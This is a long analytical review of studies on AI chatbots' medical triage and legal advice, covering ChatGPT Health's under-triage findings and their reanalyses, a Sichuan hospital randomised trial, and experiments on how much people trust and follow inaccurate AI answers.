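| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Pulse, a British publication for doctors, reported the 35% correctly. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) described the 64.8% as the share of "safe individuals" whom ChatGPT Health told to seek immediate care, but that figure included any advice above A, such as seeing a doctor in the next few weeks.

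ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases 34.4% of the time when it was given objective data, such as laboratory results, and 95.3% of the time when it wasn't. Most people asking from home have no laboratory results to give. Where the physicians had accepted two triage levels, about 96% of answers fell within the accepted range, and roughly 81% of all 960 answers were acceptable.

The 52% figure represents 33 missed emergencies in 64 responses to four vignettes. Two vignettes were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 28 of the 32 asthma prompts and 5 of the 32 DKA prompts. A standard confidence interval for 33 out of 64 runs from roughly 40% to 63%, but it assumes 64 independent cases. The prompts were slight variations on four texts, so the real uncertainty is much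 greater.

One of the journal's reviewers questioned whether four vignettes could support the study's main claim (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D for all 128 prompts. Including these would cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often people with real emergencies get bad advice, because the researchers decided how many cases of each kind to include.

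Ramaswamy and colleagues think ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies with classic signs but misses those that are dangerous because of how the illness is likely to develop. The results fit that explanation, but two illnesses are weak evidence for a general rule.

### When a friend or relative plays down the symptoms

The most quoted number after the 52% is an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a reassuring friend or relative. It applies only to the vignettes with two accepted levels. For these, the researchers counted how often ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its answer to the basic version of the same vignette. It differed in 32 of 240 prompts with a reassuring remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%).

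The remark therefore made a change four times as likely, not 11.7 times. The odds ratio from the raw counts is (32/208) ÷ (8/232), or about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that compares prompts within the same scenario. Such a model gives a larger odds ratio when some scenarios are much more prone to changes than others.

According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, the remarks "markedly shifted recommendations toward less urgent care". But the odds ratio counts changes in both directions, and only 21 of the 40 were towards less urgent care. The researchers counted 3 of the 480 answers as below the range the physicians had accepted.

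In the vignettes where the only correct answer was C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with the relative's reassuring remark than without it (13.4% against 17.9%), but chance could explain the difference. The study therefore offers little evidence that such reassurance makes ChatGPT Health miss clear emergencies. Race and gender also had no significant effect, although the interval for race was wide enough to include a serious disadvantage for Black patients.

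### Confidence scores and explanations

Reviewers also asked whether the confidence scores could help identify errors. The scores averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 8 points in each group. If the scores in both groups roughly followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

When the researchers compared only answers to the same vignette, they found no significant link between confidence and accuracy and concluded that confidence was "not an informative signal". That comparison leaves out the differences between vignettes, which a user would most want a confidence score to show. But even across all the vignettes, a gap of three points is too small to help a user much.

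In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) analyzed ChatGPT Health's published answers to 78 vignettes, including those added during peer review, and found that its average confidence was 2.7 points below its accuracy of 84.6%. DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small open model, was overconfident by 31.2 points on the same vignettes. As with Gopalan and Hu's disease predictor, though, the average can hide a badly calibrated group. ChatGPT Health was right on only 48% of the original emergency prompts, the cases where mistakes matter most. If its confidence on those prompts was near its 76% average for wrong answers, it was overconfident on them by more than 25 points.

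Some answers described a danger in their explanation but still recommended too little urgency. In the asthma vignette with objective data, a 36-year-old has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The patient's blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which, together with low oxygen and weak breath, points to impending respiratory failure. One answer called the carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Another described the condition as unstable and in need of prompt treatment, but both recommended C. In the DKA vignette, one answer correctly identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and also recommended C, although even mild DKA is an emergency.

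A doctor would notice the contradiction in these answers, but a patient might well see only a careful explanation followed by permission to wait. The published examples are a selection, so they don't show how common this pattern was.

OpenAI also designed ChatGPT Health to show a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline when a user may be at risk, but the banner was unreliable. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Mount Sinai describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts look more erratic than inverted. For patients with active suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses if they had identified a method and 23 of 96 if they had not, and all 23 came from a single scenario. Most worryingly, for one patient the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt included no laboratory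 results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although the risk was the same.

### The same cases in a different format

The four letters had no option for a recommendation to be seen within hours, at a clinic if possible, which falls between C (24 to 48 hours) and D (the emergency department now). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the reported failure came from features of the test such as this gap. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

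Their first experiment used 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models got 63.6% right under exam-style instructions like those in the original test, and 70.1% when they received an ordinary patient message and answered in their own words. The most striking result came from an asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format, changing only the form of the answer. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 (16%) and Gemini 3 Flash in 6 (24%). In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

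An earlier version of the paper contained only this experiment, and in its title the researchers blamed the format, not the models. They retreated from that claim because of the second experiment, which tested six models on the 60 original vignettes in their basic version, without reassuring remarks or obstacles to care. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency. Two language models then converted the free-text answers into letters, following instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

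| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, free text did slightly worse than the original prompt overall and much worse on the emergencies. The asthma result did not carry over to the original vignettes. None of the 12 free-text answers to the patient-style version of the symptoms-only asthma case gave the emergency department as the main recommendation.

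Every answer that fell short of D scored C and recommended care the same day, not a two-day wait, so the 50% is weaker support for the original finding than it first appears. For asthma without objective data, the models advised being seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. For DKA without objective data, they told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they had no way to check. A patient with DKA who followed that advice would probably end up in the emergency department. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers made the need for urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

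Fraile Navarro and colleagues also asked a physician to review a sample of the answers without seeing the scores. The physician judged 20 of 23 to be safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues had based that urgency rating on American and British asthma guidelines. The disagreement matters because asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies, though one doctor's opinion doesn't overturn the rating.

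The reanalysis says in its discussion that "identical advice" scored differently in different formats, but the models generated a new answer for each format. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the models may actually have given less urgent advice when they wrote in prose. The experiment shows that the format affects the measured error rate, but it doesn't show how much of the change comes from the scoring.

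### How much the format explains

Format alone cannot explain ChatGPT Health's results, because other models did better with the same prompts. All six models in the reanalysis chose D every time for the asthma vignette with objective data when given the original wording and letters. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of that vignette's 16 variants, including the basic one. The difference may come from the underlying model, which the study log recorded as a version of GPT-5 mini, or from how OpenAI had set up the product. The asthma vignette without objective data was hard for all seven systems. The six models chose D in 4 of 12 responses, and ChatGPT Health did so in 1 of 16.

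The fairest comparison between the two studies uses only the basic versions of the four emergency vignettes. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four, or 25%, and the six models missed 16.7%. That difference means little with so few cases. The other variants can change the results considerably. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the DKA vignette without objective data, it chose D in all eight variants without a reassuring remark but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 chose D in all 16. A relative's reassurance may therefore be more dangerous with some models than the original study found with ChatGPT Health.

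*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for answers that name a danger and then advise waiting. The study examined the internal activity of three small open models as they worked through the same vignettes. A simple classifier could use the activity recorded while a model processed a case to tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00), whether the model was about to answer with a letter or in prose. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter, so the information about urgency did not fully carry over into the answer. ChatGPT Health may have the same problem, but it runs on a different and probably much larger model.

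Having to choose a letter also lowered accuracy in one of the three models and raised it in the other two, though one of those increases could be due to chance. Switching to free text does not by itself remove the effect of format.

Doctors have a comparable tool, OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on medical literature. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the original 960 prompts through it in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, all of them in vignettes without objective data, and reassuring remarks had no detectable effect. It was no better than ChatGPT Health at recognising that someone could stay at home, and it over-triaged 68.0% of those cases. It declined to choose a triage level in 65 responses, all to less urgent vignettes without objective data. The value of abstaining in those cases depends on whether the user has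 more information to give.

### Tests of other chatbots and OpenAI's response

A larger test suggests that missing half of all emergencies is not typical of chatbots. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes and a similar four-level scale. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. Of their 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells health chatbots, though its own products were not among the 15.

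The answer format mattered less here. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies when they wrote a one-sentence recommendation and 94.4% when they chose a letter. This may be partly because the messages were long and contained every relevant fact, so little of the chatbots' advice had to depend on the patient's next reply.

The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. A developer could therefore reduce missed emergencies by lowering the threshold for recommending immediate care, but this would lead to more unnecessary visits. Confidence ratings were again little use for spotting mistakes, because the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. The newest chatbot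 tested came out in March 2026, so later models may behave differently.

OpenAI told Digital Health that the original study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health or how the company designed it to work. According to Pulse, OpenAI also welcomed independent research and said that it continuously updates the model. OpenAI's objection is partly fair, since the prompts did not allow follow-up questions, but it does not explain why ChatGPT Health described an asthma attack as unstable and then recommended waiting. Data on real conversations would help settle the matter, but the researchers had none when Nature Medicine's editors asked for them.

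Neither OpenAI nor Ramaswamy and colleagues appear to have replied publicly to the reanalysis. The original researchers had already answered a similar objection during peer review, when a reviewer suggested letting ChatGPT Health respond freely. They kept the letter answers, which are easier to score consistently, and listed the restriction as a limitation. They argued in the *Peer Review File* that 52% was probably a lower bound, because real users describe their symptoms less clearly than a physician writing a vignette. That is plausible for a single message, but real users can also answer questions, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

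### From a wrong letter to a missed emergency

No patients took part in these tests. The researchers wrote or generated the messages and scored the replies, and nobody had to decide whether to go to hospital. None of the tests included a second message from the patient, such as one reporting a glucose reading, which might have led to more urgent advice.

The effect on patients depends on how many follow the advice and, as in the individual cases, on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose 100 people with an emergency ask a chatbot, and 48 get advice to go to hospital at once while 52 get advice to see a doctor within two days, close to the proportions in the original study. Suppose 80% of each group follow the advice and the rest do what they would have done anyway. If 40 of the 100 would have gone to hospital without asking, about 46 now go, so the chatbot has helped despite missing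 about half the emergencies. If 70 would have gone without asking, only about 52 now go, so about 18 more people stay away from hospital.

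## A hospital trial that gave patients a chatbot before their appointment

A randomised trial can show what happens to similar people who don't get a chatbot, a comparison that lawsuits and written test cases lack. Chen, Li and colleagues ran such a trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025 and reported it in *Directional AI Advice* (2026). Patients with access to a chatbot before their appointment received fewer prescriptions and had more diagnostic tests than patients without it. The chatbot's advice had also tended towards fewer prescriptions and more tests.

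### Two layers of randomisation

Patients booked online, on average about a day ahead. After some bookings, the system sent the patient a personal link to the chatbot, and the hospital sent a message encouraging its use. A startup had adapted the chatbot from a widely used general-purpose model. It asked about symptoms and gave personalised answers, and its screens displayed a reminder that clinical decisions should follow the doctor's recommendations. Visits at the hospital last about nine minutes, and patients in China book specialists directly, without a family doctor to advise them first.

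The researchers randomly assigned 117 of 179 doctors to a group whose patients might get a link to the chatbot, and the other 62 to a group whose patients never would. Each booking with one of the 117 then had an even chance of getting the link. There were 5,828 completed visits with access to the chatbot, 5,838 to the same doctors without access, and 6,010 to the other 62 doctors.

Comparing patients of the same doctor rules out differences in doctors' habits as an explanation. But a doctor whose patients keep questioning antibiotics might start prescribing fewer to everyone, which would make the chatbot's effect look smaller than it was. There was no sign of this, since patients without access got much the same treatment from the doctors in this comparison as from the 62 other doctors.

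Chen (2025) registered the design of *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* in advance and named prescriptions and tests among the main outcomes, so the researchers probably did not pick those results because they looked interesting. But the registered plan was for two weeks instead of a month, and it included no prediction that the advice would favour tests over medicines. It also listed the length of visits as a main outcome, but the paper does not report the effect on it. The changes in prescribing and testing are therefore better supported than the explanation for them.

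### What the chatbot advised

The logs cover conversations before 956 visits. About four-fifths of the conversations were a single question and answer. Two-thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Patients brought up tests in 8.5% of their messages and general medicines, a category that excludes antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, in 11.4%. The chatbot brought up each of these two topics in more than 58% of its replies.

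For each topic in a reply, GPT-4o labeled whether the chatbot had recommended the treatment or test and, separately, whether the chatbot had raised any caution.

| Topic | Recommended without caution | Recommended with caution | Caution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| General medicines | 19.1% | 44.2% | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 5.3% |
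| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 13.4% | 74.2% | 4.6% |

The chatbot attached a caution to 69.7% of its mentions of general medicines and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but to only 3.3% of its mentions of tests. It still recommended general medicines in 63.3% of mentions, usually with a warning, and mostly discouraged only antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine.

The coding rules probably widened the gap. Listing a test with its purpose counted as recommending it, but telling a patient to ask a doctor whether to take a medicine did not count as recommending the medicine. In one published example of a recommendation without caution, the chatbot told the patient to get a blood count if a fever worsened or lasted beyond the third day, which is conditional advice. A routine warning about side effects could also count as a caution about a medicine, though it expresses no doubt that the medicine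 works. The difference between tests and antibiotics is too large for coding alone to explain, but the 94.5% figure overstates how often the chatbot flatly told patients to have a test.

### From access to use

The table below gives the effects in percentage points. The third column compares everyone who got the link, whether or not they used it, with everyone who didn't. The last column estimates the effect on those who used it.

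| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of access | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits with access, or 17%. The effect of access is an average over users and non-users:

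effect of access = 0.17 × (effect on users) + 0.83 × (effect on non-users).

If the link had no effect on people who ignored it, the second term is zero, and the effect on users is 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction. It may not hold here because patients with access also got a message encouraging them to use the tool, and according to the registration, the researchers prompted them to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit. Some may have done so with a search engine or another chatbot. If the messages alone lowered prescribing among non-users by one point, the effect on users would be (4.6 − 0.83) ÷ 0.17, or about 22 points. If they lowered it by two points, the effect on users would be about 17 points.

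A 27-point fall is also large for what was usually one exchange with a chatbot, which is some reason to think the true effect of use is smaller. Even if the assumption holds, the figure applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot, and they were more often young, male and employed. The 4.6-point effect of access does not depend on the assumption.

Total spending averaged 206 yuan per visit, and access to the chatbot lowered it by an estimated 0.5 yuan, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −15 to +14. The trial therefore can't rule out a change of up to about 7% in either direction. Spending on medicines fell by about 7 yuan and spending on tests rose by about 6, though the rise could be due to chance.

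Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse short-term outcomes, but their only evidence was return visits. Patients who got worse and went to another hospital or stayed at home would not be counted. The small fall in return visits is also no longer even marginally significant when the analysis allows for similarities between patients of the same doctor.

Three to six months later, prescribing no longer differed between the two groups. Visits by patients given access to the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, but that result is only marginally significant.

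### How the advice reached the doctor

Of the survey respondents who had used the chatbot, 80.6% said they had told their doctor about it. Access to the chatbot had a larger effect among doctors who called patients' outside medical knowledge "very helpful", reducing prescribing by about 10 points and increasing testing by about 9. Among the other doctors, the changes were 3.5 points and less than 1 point.

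Chen and colleagues say the effects were largely absent among doctors who emphasise strict authority. That is too strong, because those doctors' prescribing still fell by about 3 points. The doctors also gave their views after the trial, so a month of seeing patients who had chatbot advice may have influenced their answers.

The pattern suggests that doctors were doing what patients asked. They may also have ordered some tests to protect themselves against complaints from better-informed patients. Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, registered an experiment for 2026 that would test doctors' responses more directly. In it, trained people pose as patients and bring AI suggestions to doctors.

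Chen and colleagues also report that access to the chatbot reduced patients' satisfaction and their intention to follow the doctor's advice. The evidence is stronger for the effect on intention. In the survey, 84.5% of patients with access said they would follow the advice fully, compared with about 90% of the other patients. The share who were very satisfied was 83.3%, compared with about 86%, a gap that chance could explain. Only 13% of patients responded to the survey, and the rate was lower among those with access. Hospital records show no clear difference in how many patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors ordered, but they don't show who took the medicines at home.

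Patients can like a chatbot and still be less satisfied with the appointment. In the trial, 84% of users who responded rated the chatbot very helpful. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google chatbots that took patients through a structured plan, including questions to ask the doctor, with a minimally prompted one. Satisfaction with the tool was 74% for the structured version and 62% for the minimally prompted one. But every patient in that study had a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure prescribing or testing.

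### When caution follows the topic

In this trial, unlike in the tests of triage advice, a chatbot changed real medical decisions, even though a doctor made the final decision and the screens carried a disclaimer. This fits other evidence that people readily follow AI advice. The trial provides less evidence about the danger of staying at home, because every patient had already booked an appointment. Those with access to the chatbot were no more likely to miss theirs.

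The trial also shows that a chatbot can sound cautious and still be poorly calibrated. If patients get a warning about nearly every antibiotic whatever their condition, they learn nothing from it about their own case. The warning may still make all of them less willing to take an antibiotic, including those who need one.

Too much caution on one topic and too little on another can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a chatbot suggests medicines and tests equally often, and both kinds of suggestion are right 60% of the time, but its wording conveys 40% confidence in medicines and 80% in tests. Its average confidence is 60%, which matches its accuracy, even though it is underconfident by 20 points about medicines and overconfident by 20 points about tests. Both errors push patients away from medicines and towards tests, so their effects on patients' choices add up.

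Too much confidence in tests also does harm. If 1 in 100 people tested has a disease, and the test wrongly flags 5% of those without it, the test will produce about five false alarms for every real case.

The logs show that the chatbot's advice differed sharply by topic, and the trial shows that treatment moved in the same direction. This doesn't prove that the chatbot was miscalibrated in this way, since nobody judged whether each medicine or test was right for the patient. If almost everyone needed the tests it suggested, its confidence in them was justified.

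### Does liability explain the pattern?

Chen and colleagues attribute the one-sided caution to developers' fear of being sued. If a chatbot recommends a medicine that harms someone, its developer may be liable, but patients and the health system bear the cost of an unnecessary test. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. One of its goals is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". The October 2025 version keeps that goal.

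This is good evidence that OpenAI thinks about liability, but weak evidence that liability caused the pattern in the logs. The same document lists preventing serious harm to users as a goal, which is another reason to be cautious about medicines when nobody has examined the patient. Its general rule for medical questions, to give information without definitive advice, is the same for tests and medicines. OpenAI specifically tells models to avoid recommending treatments or medication only in the guidance on mental health. OpenAI also wrote the document for its own models, and Chen and colleagues don't say which company's model the startup used.

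Ordinary medical practice could explain much of the pattern. Most patients were asking what was causing their symptoms, and a doctor would often want a test before choosing a drug. Antibiotic overuse is well documented in China, which is a medical reason to discourage people from taking antibiotics on their own. Local rules may also have played a part. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* reports that Chinese regulations prohibit AI-generated prescriptions. That would give a startup working with a Chinese hospital a reason to be careful about medicines even if no patient ever sued.

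Chen and colleagues also sent patients' opening messages to six other models. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, but did so for medicines in only 10% to 56%. The researchers argue that caution about medicines would not vary so much between models if it reflected only the medical evidence. This suggests that design matters, but it doesn't show that developers were thinking about liability. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 also differed, though OpenAI would face the lawsuits over both. GPT-4o's figure is high partly because phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" were coded as recommendations without caution.

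A study with simulated patients is harder to reconcile with the liability explanation. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025), trained people posed as patients with asthma or unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, and consulted chatbots acting as doctors. The table gives the share of consultations with at least one unnecessary test or inappropriate medicine.

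| Who gave the advice | Consultations | Unnecessary test | Inappropriate medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot | 384 | 91.9% | 57.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 40 | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40 | 100% | 60.0% |
| Primary care doctors | 40 | 35.0% | 20.0% |

The chatbots diagnosed the illness correctly far more often than the doctors did, but they also readily recommended medicines. ChatGPT-4o prescribed an average of 5.5 medicines per consultation, compared with 0.65 for the doctors. If fear of lawsuits had led developers to train these models to strongly avoid recommending medicines, giving them the role of doctor should not have changed that so easily.

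The comparison isn't exact, because angina and asthma call for medicines more clearly than many of the complaints in the trial. Still, the chatbots readily suggested tests in both studies, while their caution about medicines seems to depend on the chatbot's role and the patient's illness. Liability may well contribute to that caution. A better way to find out would be to compare advice from similar models before and after a change in the law on who pays for a chatbot's mistakes.

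### Whether patients were better off

For every 1,000 visits by patients with access to the chatbot, about 46 fewer ended with a prescription and 27 more included a test. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe, so many of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary, but some may have been for medicines that patients needed. Chen and colleagues don't say whether the changes were good or bad for patients overall, and we can't tell from their data.

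Whether the reduction helped overall depends on how many of the 46 missing prescriptions patients needed and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose going without a needed medicine does nine times as much harm as taking an unnecessary one. The reduction then helps only if the unneeded prescriptions outnumber the needed ones by more than nine to one, which means patients needed fewer than five of the 46. The trial did not measure how many they needed, which would require doctors to review the individual cases.

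The additional tests are similarly hard to interpret. Some may have caught an illness the doctor would have missed, while others may have led only to expense and a false alarm. Chen and colleagues report how many patients had tests and what the tests cost, but not the results. Lower compliance is also ambiguous, since a patient who ignores a doctor's advice may be avoiding an unnecessary drug or refusing a useful one.

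## How people judge and follow inaccurate medical and legal answers

The Sichuan trial can't show how much overreliance there was, because nobody checked whether the chatbot's advice was right. Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement or another source would have been better. To measure it, researchers must know both that the advice was wrong and that the person acted on it, and most studies establish only one.

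### Medical answers that physicians had graded

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health forum, and had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians answered yes, maybe or no to whether each of the model's answers was accurate. The researchers classed an answer as high accuracy if no physician said no and at most two said maybe. This was true of 56% of the answers, and they classed the rest as low accuracy. They drew 30 answers of each kind, added 30 by doctors, and ran three experiments with 100 people in each.

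In the second experiment, people imagined they were the patient and rated ten randomly chosen answers without knowing who had written them. Apart from the first column, the figures are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trust | Would follow the advice | Would seek medical attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
| Model, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.66 |
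| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.42 |

People rated the high-accuracy answers significantly better than the doctors' answers on validity and trust, and the low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors'. The differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. People were therefore about as ready to follow a low-accuracy answer as any other, which Shekar and colleagues consider dangerous.

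But the "low accuracy" group included some fairly good answers. If three physicians said maybe and one said yes, the answer went into the low group, although none had called it wrong. These physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the model's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been as accurate as the doctors' answers, in which case people who rated them equally would have been right.

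The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison. Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that doctors volunteer on such forums and probably weren't trying to give their best answers. When one person asked how to diagnose a suspected nerve problem in the head, the doctor mostly repeated the question and recommended seeing a primary care doctor or a neurologist, while the model described the examination and tests that lead to a diagnosis.

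The other two experiments looked at the source of the answers. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the third, each person saw a label attributing all the answers to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The labels had little effect on most ratings. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor, but the labels had no detectable effect on their trust in the low-accuracy ones. An "AI" label may therefore do little to protect people from inaccurate answers.

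*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, published in NEJM AI in 2025, used a version of GPT-3 that predated ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since replaced several times. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models because those also generate false information. Newer models make fewer mistakes and write better, so their remaining errors could be harder to spot, but the experiment didn't test this.

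People notice some wrong answers. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in a child. On average, 75% of people agreed that an answer was accurate when it was, and 23% agreed when it wasn't. Trust was about 2 points lower for inaccurate answers on a seven-point scale. In Shekar and colleagues' study, trust differed by 0.2 points on a five-point scale between the two groups of model answers.

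The mistakes in the newer study were probably easier to catch. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write some deliberately wrong answers, and they classified the answers themselves, without a clinician. The complaints were common, and every participant saw two accurate answers and one inaccurate answer about each. A patient usually gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Even under these easier conditions, 36% of participants accepted the wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision, and 27% accepted the wrong one about chest pain.

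The participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative, and tone made little difference to how they judged the advice. This is weak evidence because tone did not vary independently of accuracy across the 15 exchanges, but it suggests that readers may not take mild hedging as a sign of doubt.

### Legal advice from a model and from lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison for law in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, presented at CHI 2025, a human-computer interaction conference. They wrote 18 questions on UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real questions from an online forum. GPT-4o and three specialist lawyers answered them. One lawyer was a co-author, but none of the three saw the model's answers or knew how the researchers would use their own.

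People without legal training then rated the statement "I would feel confident acting on the advice provided" from 1 to 9. The table gives the average ratings.

| Experiment | People | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and the second experiment confirmed this with a smaller gap. When people knew the source, there was no significant difference. Labelling the source seems to have made people more willing to act on the lawyers' advice without making them less willing to act on the model's, which had a slightly higher average among people who knew it came from AI. However, these were different groups of 50 people, and the evidence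 that the label changed the gap is weak. The averages were all around 7 out of 9, so people felt fairly confident acting on either kind of advice.

In a third experiment, 110 people judged who had written each answer. They did slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.59 against 0.5 for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues offer two possible reasons why people preferred the model's advice, but they tested neither. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', at 124 words on average against 170, but harder to read on a standard measure, and people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The researchers also suggest that lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides of an argument, while models often sound overconfident.

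They also did not check whether the advice was correct, so we can't tell whether the preference was a mistake. Their published examples suggest it sometimes was. In one, the council had refused permission for a metal fence and told the owner to put up a timber one. GPT-4o cited some planning law and advised the owner to comply and consult a professional. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, an owner who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

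In another example, someone asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated the name as if the law were real and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer inferred that the ticket was probably for breaching section 5 of a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader who can't check the statute sees two confident answers, and the wrong one uses the name from the question.

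### What people say they did

The people who rated these answers had neither the illness nor the legal problem, and they may not have acted as they said they would. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied people asking about their own lives. In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

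Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, which also received suggestions, 59.5% said they had. People who had talked about health were more likely to follow the advice than those who had talked about their careers (73.0% against 64.8%). Law was not one of the topics.

The researchers found no clear relationship between the stakes of the advice and whether people followed it, and more than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. To measure the stakes, they used a model to grade how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems than about milder or more severe ones, but even for the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

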